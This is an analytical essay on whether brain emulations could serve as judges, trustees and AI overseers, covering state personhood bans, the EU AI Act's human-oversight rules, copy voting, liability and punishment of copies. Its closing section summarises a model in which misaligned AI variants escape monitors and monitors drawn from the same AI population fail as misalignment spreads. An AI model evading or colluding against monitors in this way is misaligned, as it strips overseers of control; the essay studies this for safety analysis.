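If people left all judging to AI for several generations, there might be nobody alive who had presided over a difficult trial. Emulations of earlier judges could fill the gap if the public still wanted humanlike judges. Even then, they would mainly be useful as teachers, because training a new human judge for ten years at $400,000 a year would cost $4 million, as much as running an emulation for 100 hours.

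People's wish to be judged by their own kind now favours living judges over emulations, but that advantage would weaken in a society where many of the people in court were emulations. An emulated defendant might prefer an emulated judge who knew what it was like to fear deletion or to meet a copy of oneself, and might find it degrading to be judged by someone who thought of it as a program.

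## Legal personhood for emulations

An emulated judge could not sit in court unless the law let it hold the office, however much people trusted it. Much would depend on legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. No court has heard a case involving an emulation, so the evidence comes from existing statutes and from analogies with companies, children and others that the law does not treat as ordinary adults.

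### What each role requires

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) compares two theories of what a legal person is. Under the orthodox theory, which the jurist John Chipman Gray set out in 1909, anything with legal rights or duties, including a company, is a person. The legal scholar Visa Kurki thinks this fits some cases badly. For example, laws against cruelty seem to give animals rights, yet judges do not treat animals as persons. Kurki's bundle theory therefore describes personhood as a cluster of capacities and protections, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. The active ones include making contracts, bringing lawsuits and being liable for crimes and damage. The passive ones include protection of life and liberty, owning property, and not being anyone's property. A baby has passive protections but hardly any of the active capacities.

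The bundle theory is more useful for emulations because different jobs need different parts of the bundle. A manager needs authority to sign contracts for the company, and should be liable to its owners for abusing that authority. A trustee, who looks after property for someone else's benefit, must be able to hold legal title to it, sue people who damage it, and be sued by the beneficiaries. A judge does not need to own property, but must be eligible for the office, punishable for taking bribes, and protected from anyone who might want to delete it because of its rulings. A legislator needs the same protection, and in many places must be a qualified voter to stand for election.

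The passive protections matter to the public as well as to the emulation. Without them, a company that owned an emulated judge could switch it off the night before a ruling. If thieves copied the judge's files, the legal victim would probably be the company, whereas Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

The law can also impose duties on someone without giving them much protection. American courts held enslaved people criminally responsible while treating them as property. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Taney ruled that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a statute against stealing mail. An emulation that could go to prison but could not own anything would be in a similar position.

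### How existing law would classify an emulation

According to Liebman, no court or country has recognised an AI as a legal person, with the possible exception of Saudi Arabia. It announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which was probably a publicity stunt. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that legislatures in at least nine American states have introduced or passed laws denying that AI can have personhood, consciousness or moral status.

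| State | Status | What the text excludes from personhood | Does it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | law since 2022 | AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals, nature | probably |
| North Dakota | law since 2023 | AI, inanimate objects, animals, nature | probably |
| Utah | law since 2024 | AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories | probably |
| Tennessee | law since 2026 | AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware, machines | yes |
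| Ohio | bill in committee | any software that can simulate humanlike thinking | yes |

Utah's law would give an emulation's lawyer the most room to argue. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* but does not define artificial intelligence. The lawyer could argue that an emulation's intelligence is natural because nobody designed the brain it came from. However, another chapter of Utah's code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 13-72-101* (2026), defines AI as "a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes an emulated judge. That definition applies only to its own chapter, but a court might well borrow it. The lawyer would then have to show that a mind running on thousands of chips is not an inanimate object.

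In North Dakota, an emulation could make a slightly different argument, that it is the same human being as its original. The Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* includes individuals among persons, and *Section 1-01-49 Other General Definitions* defines an individual as a human being, without mentioning species. But the bill excludes AI immediately after listing the persons, and a court would probably apply that exclusion to an emulation.

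Tennessee's law leaves no such room, because every emulation is a software program. The law became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. An earlier version would also have excluded software from the terms "life" and "natural person", according to Legilist's *SB 837*, but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person".

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes furthest. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". A lawyer could use Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction to object that an emulation reproduces the causes of thinking rather than simulating it. That objection would probably fail, because the definition covers learning and problem solving by any computational method. The bill would declare emulations nonsentient, bar them from owning a house, marrying or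 managing a company, and make their owners pay for any harm they did. It has not left its House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

The sponsors of these laws seem to have been worried about other things. Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights and a brothel staffed by robots, and Utah's complained about environmentalists using personhood as a weapon. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots running for office and AI chief executives. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their AI. That concern applies equally to emulations, because a company could blame an emulated treasurer who had no money to pay damages.

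Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2, but Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April 2026. The sponsor hoped to revive some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

At present, American law gives emulations no advantage over engineered AI, and in these states it would probably treat both as things. Legislators could change that quickly. Idaho's first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and to inanimate objects, which arguably include companies. Within a week, the sponsor inserted the word "nonhuman" and a clause protecting companies. Legislators could make a similar exception for emulations, but none of the laws that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or a scientific review that would force them to consider it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf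 of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the courts' powers. Even if the group wins, a court would still have to decide whether an emulation is a person.

### Identity, statute or company

An emulation could claim to be its original. If the original died in the scan, the emulation would ask to keep the original's house, contracts and licence to practise law. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. The heirs would have a strong motive to disagree, and under present law they would probably win by presenting the body as proof of death.

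Philosophy is unlikely to settle such a case. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, allows that psychological continuity may be all there is to being the same person, but warns that later discoveries could change that view, as genetics changed views of fatherhood. Before genetics, it was reasonable to think a man was a child's father if he and the mother accepted him in that role. DNA then revealed a further fact, genetic parentage, which many societies now treat as legally important. A similar discovery about consciousness could cast doubt on decades of inheritances and appointments involving emulations.

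The identity claim is much weaker if the original is still alive, which a future non-destructive scan might allow. Two people cannot hold the same judge's seat, and a court would presumably leave it with the living human. If the original is dead but a thousand copies exist, each has an equally good claim. Kent notes that a future theory might allow a person only one successor, even among functionally identical copies, but nobody now knows how to pick that copy. The original could name one in a will, but that copy would inherit as a chosen heir and be no more the original than the others.

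A legislature could avoid these disputes by creating a new legal status for emulations. An emulation would begin as a new person with no property or licences, so a living original would lose nothing. The statute could also grant only the capacities that a role required. For example, an emulated trustee could hold title to property and answer lawsuits but could not vote.

Deciding how to count copies would be the hard part of drafting such a statute. In a 2014 article on the ethics of emulation, which *Can software suffer?* (2014) summarises, Sandberg asks what legal status several parallel emulations would have, and what it would mean to "kill" one while the others kept running. If each copy is a person, ending a spur after an hour's work might be homicide. If the whole clan is one person, ending a copy is more like forgetting an afternoon, which is roughly how Hanson expects ems to see it.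 But a copy that changed its mind and wanted to live would then have no rights of its own.

The easiest way around the problem today is for an emulation to act through a company. The company would own the assets, sign the contracts and answer lawsuits, while the emulation made the decisions. A living original could be the director and take legal responsibility for approving those decisions. A thousand copies could run the same company, which would still be one legal person. Idaho's statute protects business entities that the state recognised "as such" before July 2022. A company formed later would be protected only if a court read that as referring to kinds of company rather than particular companies, which is the more sensible reading.

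However, the company's rights would not protect the emulation from its shareholders, who could vote to delete it. A company also cannot serve as a judge or stand for parliament. Engineered AI could use the same arrangement. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. A company can therefore help an emulation do business, but gives it no legal advantage over cheaper engineered AI.

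### Votes when minds can be copied

Legislators who gave emulations full citizenship would have to consider the effect on elections. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

Hardware currently limits the danger. Adding 10,000 emulated voters would take 200 million H100-equivalents at Binder's central estimate, about five times the world's projected stock at the end of 2026. But if prices fell to the $200 an hour used in earlier examples, and every emulation running on election day could vote, running 10,000 of them for an hour would cost $2 million. Someone trying to win a close mayoral race could afford that. If cost fell in proportion to speed, running them at a thousandth of human speed would cost only $2,000.

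Hanson thinks that one em, one vote would work badly and that speed-weighted voting is feasible. Under that system, an em running at twice human speed would have two votes and one running at half speed would have half a vote. Hanson assumes that running costs are roughly proportional to speed. If each unit of speed costs k dollars an hour, a budget of B dollars an hour buys

B ÷ k

votes, however many minds share the hardware. One em at a thousand times human speed has the same voting power as a thousand ems at human speed, so nobody gains votes by splitting a fast mind into slow ones. The $2,000 trick would therefore buy only ten votes.

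Speed-weighting does not stop a rich buyer from paying the full $2 million for 10,000 votes. It also depends on faster emulations costing more to run, but Binder estimates that an operator could run an emulation up to five times faster, and increase its votes in proportion, without renting more chips. Officials would have to know how fast every emulation was running, including those on private computers, which is why Hanson says the system needs intrusive monitoring.

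A long residence requirement would make buying votes harder. If emulations had to run continuously for four years before they could vote, running 10,000 of them at $200 an hour each would cost about $70 billion. But a company could copy one loyal employee 10,000 times and put the copies to work, and if they earned their running costs, the company would get their votes almost free.

Giving each clan a single vote would remove that temptation, but a living original would then share the vote with any copies. This seems fair on the day of copying, but less so after fifty years, when the copies may have different friends, opinions and interests. Limits on copying would avoid the unfairness, though they would restrict one of the main commercial uses of emulations. While emulations are expensive and hold only a few dozen posts, they would not swing many elections, so a legislature could begin by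 giving them the legal capacities their jobs require and leave voting until later.

### Liability shared among copies

Suppose an emulated treasurer steals $10 million on Monday and makes nine copies of itself on Tuesday. All ten remember stealing the money. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds people responsible for what they did earlier in life, and suggest that related copies could share responsibility similarly. For compensation, the court could make each of the ten liable for the whole sum but let the victim collect it only once.

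A prison sentence is harder to divide among copies. If a court split ten years equally, a thief could make 3,650 copies and each would serve one day. The court would have to give every copy the full sentence, even though the total would be far more than one human thief would serve.

If the treasurer makes the copies first and one of them then steals the money, the other nine have not stolen anything. Their shared character is a good reason to remove them from office during an investigation, but not to imprison them.

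A clan could still agree to pay for its members' mistakes, as Hanson expects. For example, 1,000 emulated treasurers might each have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $50 million loss, which few of them could pay alone. If their failures are independent, a shared fund of $200 million will cover the year's losses more than 99 per cent of the time. But if a new kind of fraud fools all thousand at once, they will lose $50 billion and the fund will pay victims less than half a cent on the dollar. Clan liability therefore works well for individual lapses, but not for the shared blind spots that make copies dangerous. A regulator would probably have to require insurance from outside the clan, or limit how many copies could hold similar posts.

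### Punishing a mind with a backup

A purely selfish official will refuse a bribe if the expected punishment is worse than the bribe is good:

cS > G,

where c is the chance of conviction, S is how bad the punishment would be for the official and G is the value of the bribe. If the bribe is worth $1 million and the chance of conviction is one in four, the punishment has to seem worse than losing $4 million. For most people, prison and disgrace easily would.

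An emulation with a backup from last month might lose only a month of memories if it were deleted. If it regarded the backup as itself and valued a month at $50,000, the expected punishment would be $12,500, far too little to outweigh the bribe. A court could order the backup deleted too, but if the backup predated the offer of the bribe, the court would be destroying someone who had done nothing wrong.

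Archived copies offer a partial solution. Investigators could run copies from successive dates and question them to find out when the plan began. The court could then delete only the copies made after that point. It could also bar the whole clan from similar offices. That would hurt an emulation that cared about its clan's future, and it would be easier to justify than deleting innocent copies because nobody has a right to hold such an office.

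Imprisoning an emulation would be expensive. At $40,000 an hour, running it through a ten-year sentence would cost about $3.5 billion. Running it at five times human speed would shorten the sentence to two calendar years and cost about $700 million. Pausing it for ten years would cost only storage, but the prisoner would experience none of the sentence, though it might still dread waking to find that its friends had moved on and its skills were out of date. Hanson expects that more efficient em law might use less prison.

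A court could fine the whole clan where personal punishment would not deter a spur or a self-sacrificing copy. If a clan gains $10 million from a member's crime and the chance of conviction is one in four, a fine of more than $40 million makes the crime unprofitable. This works for a clan that wants money, but less well for one that would give up everything for a political cause, unless the court can take away something the cause needs.

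Accountability is therefore an advantage of emulations only while sanctions still deter them. When an engineered AI causes harm, the law can punish its owner, as Ohio's bill would, which gives the owner a reason to supervise it. But the owner cannot check everything an AI does in a position of trust. An emulation with savings, a reputation and a future of its own also has something to lose, and it knows about its own misconduct that the owner would miss. If the emulation has a safe backup, owns nothing or will end tomorrow, punishment can deter only the owner, as with engineered AI.

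An emulation may need quite generous rights before it can be held accountable. A court cannot fine someone who owns nothing, and the threat of dismissal means little to someone who is not allowed to resign. The state laws that make emulations property would therefore remove one of the better reasons for trusting them. An engineered AI might also be easier to deter if it had property and cared about keeping it, but a legislature would need evidence that it cared.

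### Whether origin can justify privilege

The strongest moral argument for giving emulations rights also limits how far the law can favour them over engineered AI. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two minds with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon (substrate non-discrimination), or if they came into existence in different ways (ontogeny non-discrimination).

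Together, the principles support treating a faithful, conscious emulation as the moral equal of a biological human. But they also support treating an engineered mind as the equal of the emulation if it has the same functions and experience. A legislature that accepted emulations on these grounds could not give the engineered mind lesser standing just because a company had designed it.

Its defenders could reply that no existing AI meets the condition. That may well be true, but it is hard to tell. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The evidence for consciousness is stronger for emulations, because they copy the organisation of a brain that was conscious. Kent cautions that this is not conclusive, since consciousness might depend on the brain's physical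 material as well as its organisation. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that sufficiently faithful emulations would be conscious, and that some AIs with very different designs could be too. A legislature could reasonably act on the stronger evidence first, but it would be responding to uncertainty about whether AI has experiences, and would have to reconsider as the evidence improved.

Bostrom and Shulman mention two philosophers whose views might allow exceptions. Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise the moral status of a being with lesser capacities, such as a pet or a baby. An emulation might gain status this way if it had a widow and old friends who loved it. But Warren also thinks that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status, so an engineered mind that had them would not need such relationships. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely disabled human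 has higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that created the human could so easily have produced someone with typical faculties. That might favour a badly damaged emulation over an engineered mind of equal ability, though it would be an odd reason to give the emulation legal authority, such as that of a judge.

Bostrom and Shulman accept that there can be overriding practical reasons to treat minds of equal moral status differently in law. If someone illegally made a million copies of a mind, for instance, the law might limit the copies' political power in order to remove the incentive for making them. Digital minds might also need different rules on reproduction, because they are much easier to copy than people.

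Trust can be a practical reason of this kind, but it justifies withholding powers much better than withholding protection. Many countries ban people convicted of fraud from running companies, yet assaulting them is still a crime. A legislature could let emulations serve as trustees and bar engineered AI from that role until it knew more about the AI's motives, but distrust would not justify letting an owner torment an AI that could suffer. In Kurki's terms, trust bears mainly on the active parts of the bundle.

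Even then, origin is only a rough guide to trustworthiness. A law that admitted every emulation and no engineered AI would favour a poor copy of a dishonest person over an AI with thirty years of good conduct. Licensing each candidate on its record and test results would be fairer, though it might still exclude the AI for a while if nobody could yet test its motives properly.

A legislature might also want to exclude engineered AI because voters distrust it, whatever the evidence. This is a weaker reason, since majorities have distrusted whole groups of people without cause. Bostrom and Shulman accept that non-discrimination may have to yield somewhat to what is politically feasible and broadly acceptable. That concession makes much more sense for judges and legislators, whose authority depends on public consent, than for a trustee, whose beneficiaries mainly need their money kept safe.

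Bostrom and Shulman add that AIs may be owed compensation for society's safety restrictions on them, especially once the danger has passed. A privilege for emulations that rested on trust would also need a way to end. The Regulatory Review proposes that laws against AI personhood expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or go to mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. The same clauses would suit a law that favoured emulations, because its supporters would periodically have to show that emulations were still the safer choice.

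## Rules that reserve roles for humans or emulations

Giving emulations legal capacity would only let them compete for a role. A legislature could also bar engineered AI from the role, or make it so expensive that employers stopped choosing it. Emulations might then hold the role even if they were not the better choice.

### What each rule does to the price

In the earlier example where prices have fallen, an emulated treasurer costs $400,000 a year, an engineered one costs $4,000, and a serious failure would cost the firm $50 million. The table shows how different rules would change the break-even point if whoever approves the AI's payments charges $200 an hour.

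| Rule | Yearly cost of using the AI | Cut in yearly risk the emulation must deliver | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $4,000 | 0.79 points | nobody |
| 20 per cent tax on AI | $4,800 | 0.79 points | the firm, $800 |
| A human or emulation approves every payment, in 100 hours a year | $24,000 | 0.75 points | the firm, $20,000 |
| Tax of $346,000 on each AI | $350,000 | 0.1 points | the firm, at least $346,000 |
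| Licence that engineered AI cannot hold | not available | none | the firm, $396,000 |
| Ban on advanced AI | not available | none | everyone who would have used it |

An ordinary tax barely reduces the AI's price advantage, because the AI is so cheap. Requiring someone to approve each decision creates a small job for the approver but leaves the AI doing most of the work. The AI would lose its price advantage only if approving a decision took the approver at least 99 per cent as long as making it.

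A licence requirement forces the firm to hire the emulation even if the AI is safer. The emulation's owner could also charge as much as the post was worth to the firm, unless living people could hold the licence too. In each case the firm would probably pass some of the cost on to its customers.

Liability rules can help emulations in a less obvious way. Suppose that $10 million of the $50 million loss would fall on the firm and the rest on outsiders, and that the emulation and the AI each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure. If the law makes the firm compensate outsiders only when an AI fails, the expected yearly costs are

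Engineered AI: $4,000 + 0.01 × $50,000,000 = $504,000

Emulation: $400,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $500,000

The firm saves $4,000 by choosing an emulation that is no safer, and outsiders bear an expected loss of $400,000 a year without compensation. If the firm had to compensate them whether it used an emulation or an AI, it would choose the AI. A liability rule therefore rewards trustworthiness only if it applies equally to both.

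Living people would benefit from most of these rules before emulations did, because a firm that could not use AI would hire a person until emulations became much cheaper.

### Present rules that require a human

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place. *Article 14* of the Act requires companies to design these systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its decisions and stop it with a button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

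These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, postponed their start from 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028.

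Article 14 mostly requires supervision, not approval of every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. If each check takes ten minutes, confirming a match costs about $67 with two human professionals and about $13,000 with two emulations.

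An emulation probably would not qualify as an overseer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines 68 terms but not "natural person", which lawyers normally use to mean a living human being as opposed to a company. The emulation might even need an overseer of its own. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with some autonomy, that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. An emulated manager who decided whom to hire would fit that description, and the employer would need a living person who could switch the manager off.

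As in Utah, the emulation's lawyer could reply that nobody designed the mind that makes the decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) leave some room for this argument by warning against applying the definition mechanically. But they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even if the court accepted emulations as natural persons, it should not let two copies of one original confirm a biometric match, since they would tend to make the same mistake.

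Emulated judges have a slightly better case. Recital 61 of the Act allows AI to support judges but states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A decision by a faithful copy of a human judge might count as "human-driven" more easily than the copy would count as a natural person. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, and its drafters were presumably thinking of living judges.

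The UK government's position is a call for international agreement and not yet a law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

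- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The statement does not define "human". Burnham mainly worried that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Putting an emulation in charge of that research might be enough if the aim was to keep human judgement in the process, but not if the aim was for living people to be able to stop it. The second aim seems more likely, because Burnham also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, and emulations cannot vote or stand for election. Governments that wanted emulations to count as human would have to write that into the agreement.

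### Reasons from a responsible person

Lawmakers might have a principled reason to keep some legal roles for persons. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that due process depends on communication from persons and for persons "not reducible to software". The argument has three premises:

1. People whom the law affects are entitled to reasons in language they can understand and dispute.
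2. A responsible person must give those reasons and answer for them.
3. Software cannot take that person's place.

Pasquale objects to programs that replace legal language with code, such as a red-light camera that fines drivers and takes the money from their bank accounts with no chance of appeal. The programmers of such a system have made the decisions that officials used to make, though the system may look free of human bias, and no programmer has to explain a particular fine. Pasquale does not object to a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and recommends software that helps lawyers over software that replaces them.

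Emulations cast doubt on the third premise, because if a faithful emulation is a person, then at least one person is software. Pasquale could deny that the emulation is a person, but denying it because the emulation is software would assume the conclusion, so he would need another reason.

A better reading is that software cannot replace legal reasoning because code removes the ambiguity and flexibility that judges need. An emulated judge would keep both, because its program would contain rules about how neurons behave rather than legal rules. It would interpret a statute in ordinary language, as the original judge did. But this reading would also allow engineered AI to serve as judges. Language models do not work by translating statutes into code either, and they can explain a ruling in as much detail as anyone wants.

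The remaining consideration is responsibility, and an emulation could have a real advantage there if the law gave it something to lose. Otherwise, an emulated judge would be no more accountable than a red-light camera, and the operator would have to answer for both.

Pasquale also changes "men" to "persons" in the old ideal of "a rule of law, not of men", citing Margaret Jane Radin's point that for most of the ideal's history nobody could imagine anyone but men in political life. Emulations could ask to be included in the same way, but so could an engineered AI that was able to bear responsibility. The argument therefore supports a rule in favour of responsible persons rather than one in favour of emulations.

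### A worldwide halt to advanced AI

Binder's memo concludes that emulations would be most valuable for safety if governments halted advanced AI worldwide for long enough that someone could build one. It puts the chance that such a halt is possible and emulations are useful at about 1 per cent. This comes from multiplying a guessed 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit nobody can get more easily by a guessed 10 per cent chance that international politics would then permit a halt.

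The 1 per cent is one step in a calculation of whether to fund emulation research now. Binder estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months. The money makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed during those 0.3 months. If the chance of collapse is h per month, an emulation takes T months to build and the money saves Δ months, the probability that it makes the difference is about

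hΔe^(−hT).

This is greatest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it comes to

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 per cent. Binder lowers this to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, then assumes that emulations arriving in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The benefit of the $100 million is therefore

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

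or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe.

Binder calls the framework deliberately stylized, and neither of its 10 per cent figures comes from data. If each could reasonably be anything from 3 to 30 per cent, their product could be anything from 0.09 to 9 per cent. The first figure is a guess about whether trusted emulations are worth having at all, so it cannot be evidence on that question. The 10-point cut in risk is also a guess, and Binder considers it generous. Building an emulation could easily take longer than 12 months.

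The calculation also measures the value of faster research, not an emulation's job prospects. A permanent halt would add nothing to that value, because emulations would arrive eventually anyway, but it would be ideal for an emulated judge who hoped to serve for decades. With a monthly collapse rate of 1/12, a halt would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year it took to build the emulation and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten years.

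The effect of a halt on AI development would depend largely on how capable AI was when the halt began. Binder thinks that working out how neurons learn will require AI close to human level, so a halt before that point could delay emulations by decades. A later halt would leave employers with capable AI they could keep using cheaply.

The halt could also be awkward to enforce. Governments would probably watch for large collections of chips, and an emulation needs about 20,000 of them, so inspectors would have to distinguish a computer running a person from one training a forbidden AI. But a halt would also reduce demand for chips, which would make emulations cheaper to run. Emulations would still have to compete with living people, who need no chips.

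### Firemen and second pilots

Firemen shovelled coal on steam engines, but American railways also employed them for about half a century on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend. In February 1937 the firemen's union and most railways agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel. According to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), the railways later pointed out that they had only 218 diesels at the time, compared with 43,624 steam engines. Six of the nine railways on their negotiating committee owned no diesels. The agreement cost the railways little at first but became very expensive once diesels had replaced steam.

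The union defended the rule with strikes and strike threats. By 1959 the railways were losing business to trucks, buses and planes, and claimed that unnecessary jobs cost them $500 million a year, as Time's *The Featherbedding Fight* reported. A presidential commission held 96 days of hearings and concluded in February 1962 that thousands of the firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. Canadian railways had already agreed with the union to run trains without firemen.

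The American union still refused, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike. In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company*, Judge Leventhal (1967) writes that the arbitrators let the railways abolish 90 per cent of firemen's posts but guaranteed work for life to active firemen with more than ten years' service. He adds that the railways removed 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation benefits.

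About 5,000 railroad firemen's jobs remained in 1985, when firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a deal that could have ended them. The union argued that trains needed a second person keeping watch and that drivers learned their trade as firemen. The Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* reports that a new presidential board rejected the safety argument and recommended eliminating the jobs as the firemen who held them left. The recommendation was not binding, and some states still required firemen on passenger trains.

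The two-pilot rule for airliners has lasted for better reasons. EU law requires two pilots at the controls of commercial flights, according to *ToR RMT.0739 Issue 1*, a planning document from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flew with the help of automation, which could eventually lead to single-pilot flights. EASA set out to determine whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

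In June 2025 EASA reported that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that one pilot is as safe as two (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). It wanted more research and new technology before going further. Opposition from pilots' unions also influenced the decision to pause, according to Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations*. So the second pilot, unlike a fireman on a diesel locomotive, may still be doing work that no machine can do as safely.

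The burden of proof differed too. In 1963 a presidential board recommended that the union should have to show that removing a fireman would cause undue danger, whereas in aviation the people who want to remove a pilot have to show that it would not. Who bears the burden would matter greatly for emulations, because serious failures in positions of trust are so rare that neither side could easily prove its case. An emulated judge might keep the post for a very long time if people who wanted to replace it with engineered AI had to show that the AI was as safe, but might never get the post if its supporters had to show that it was safer.

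The railways' solution, a promise of work for life, would also work badly for emulations. The railways could afford it because firemen retired and died. An emulation might do neither, so legislators who wanted a reserved role to end would have to give its holders fixed terms.

### Emulations and their owners as a lobby

People who gained from a reserved role would have a strong incentive to lobby for it. This is an inference from ordinary politics, because no such lobby exists. Suppose prices have fallen and a licensing rule makes 10,000 firms each pay $396,000 a year more for an emulation than they would for an engineered AI. That adds up to about $4 billion a year, or $13 for each person in a country of 300 million. If the owners of the emulations make a profit of $50,000 a year on each one, the rule is worth $500 million a year to them. They would lobby heavily to keep it, and few citizens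 would campaign against it to save $13 a year.

The beneficiaries would want different rules. An emulation's owner would like to make as many copies as there was demand for. An emulation that earned its own salary might prefer a limit on copying, to keep its skills scarce. Living professionals would help both keep engineered AI out, but they would have good reason to insist that the rules say "natural persons", which would exclude emulations too.

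A lobby's safety concerns can be valid even when it is self-interested. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm flight safety. Its members want to keep their jobs, but they also know more about cockpits than most people and share the danger with their passengers. Emulated overseers might also notice risks in an AI system that its developer had missed. Legislators should ask emulated overseers for evidence that outsiders can check, as EASA did with the manufacturers.

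The firemen had power because they could stop the trains. An emulation could not strike if its owner were free to pause it and start an earlier, more willing copy. If the law prevented that, emulated overseers could have more power than the firemen did. If the law also required the overseers' approval before a company released an AI system, a few dozen of them could stop every release in the country by refusing.

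Emulations in reserved roles would also have a conflict of interest in their daily work. An emulated overseer could lose its job by reporting that engineered AI had become safe enough to supervise itself, and an emulated judge might have to rule on whether an engineered AI could sit as a judge. A legislature could give those decisions to living people who were not judges or overseers, since living judges and overseers would have the same interest in keeping engineered AI out.

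## How long the advantages last under competition

Competition could wear away an emulation's advantages in four ways. Engineered AI could build a good record. An emulation could keep its office while AI made the decisions. Work could move to countries that don't reserve it for emulations. And emulations could change so much to compete that people no longer found them familiar. No emulation has ever competed for a job, so the evidence is theory, analogy and simple arithmetic.

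Some of these processes depend on how many years pass and others on how much the economy grows, and the economy could come to grow much faster per year than it does now. Hanson (2016) writes in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that the economy now doubles about every 15 years and might double roughly every month once robots do nearly all the work. Twenty doublings would take 300 years at the present rate and less than two years at the faster one.

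### A longer record for engineered AI

An employer pays for an emulation partly to avoid the uncertainty about how an engineered AI would behave in the same post. In the earlier example with $10 billion at stake, even a flawless emulation is not worth $80 million a year if the AI's yearly chance of disaster is below about 0.8 per cent. It would take 373 years of service without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is that low. If 100 similar posts used the same AI, they would accumulate those years in under four calendar years, and 1,000 posts would do it in about four and a half months.

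A law that bars AI from a job also keeps it from building a track record there. Evidence of how well AI does the job would have to come from abroad, for example from a country that let AI approve large payments and accepted the risk. If AI did well there, legislators elsewhere would have to explain why they still required emulations, and if it did badly, support for the requirement would grow.

The record might also stop being a good guide, because the AI systems in use keep changing. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants, which care about people, leave them a share x of the resources, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction s of what it has. Misaligned variants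 spread whenever

sq < x.

Suppose that aligned variants leave people 10 per cent, and that monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take 30 per cent of their resources. The expected penalty is 15 per cent, so misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the same AI population, they get worse at catching offenders as misaligned variants spread among them. In that case there is a tipping point at

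1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.33,

and once more than a third of the population is misaligned, the rest will follow.

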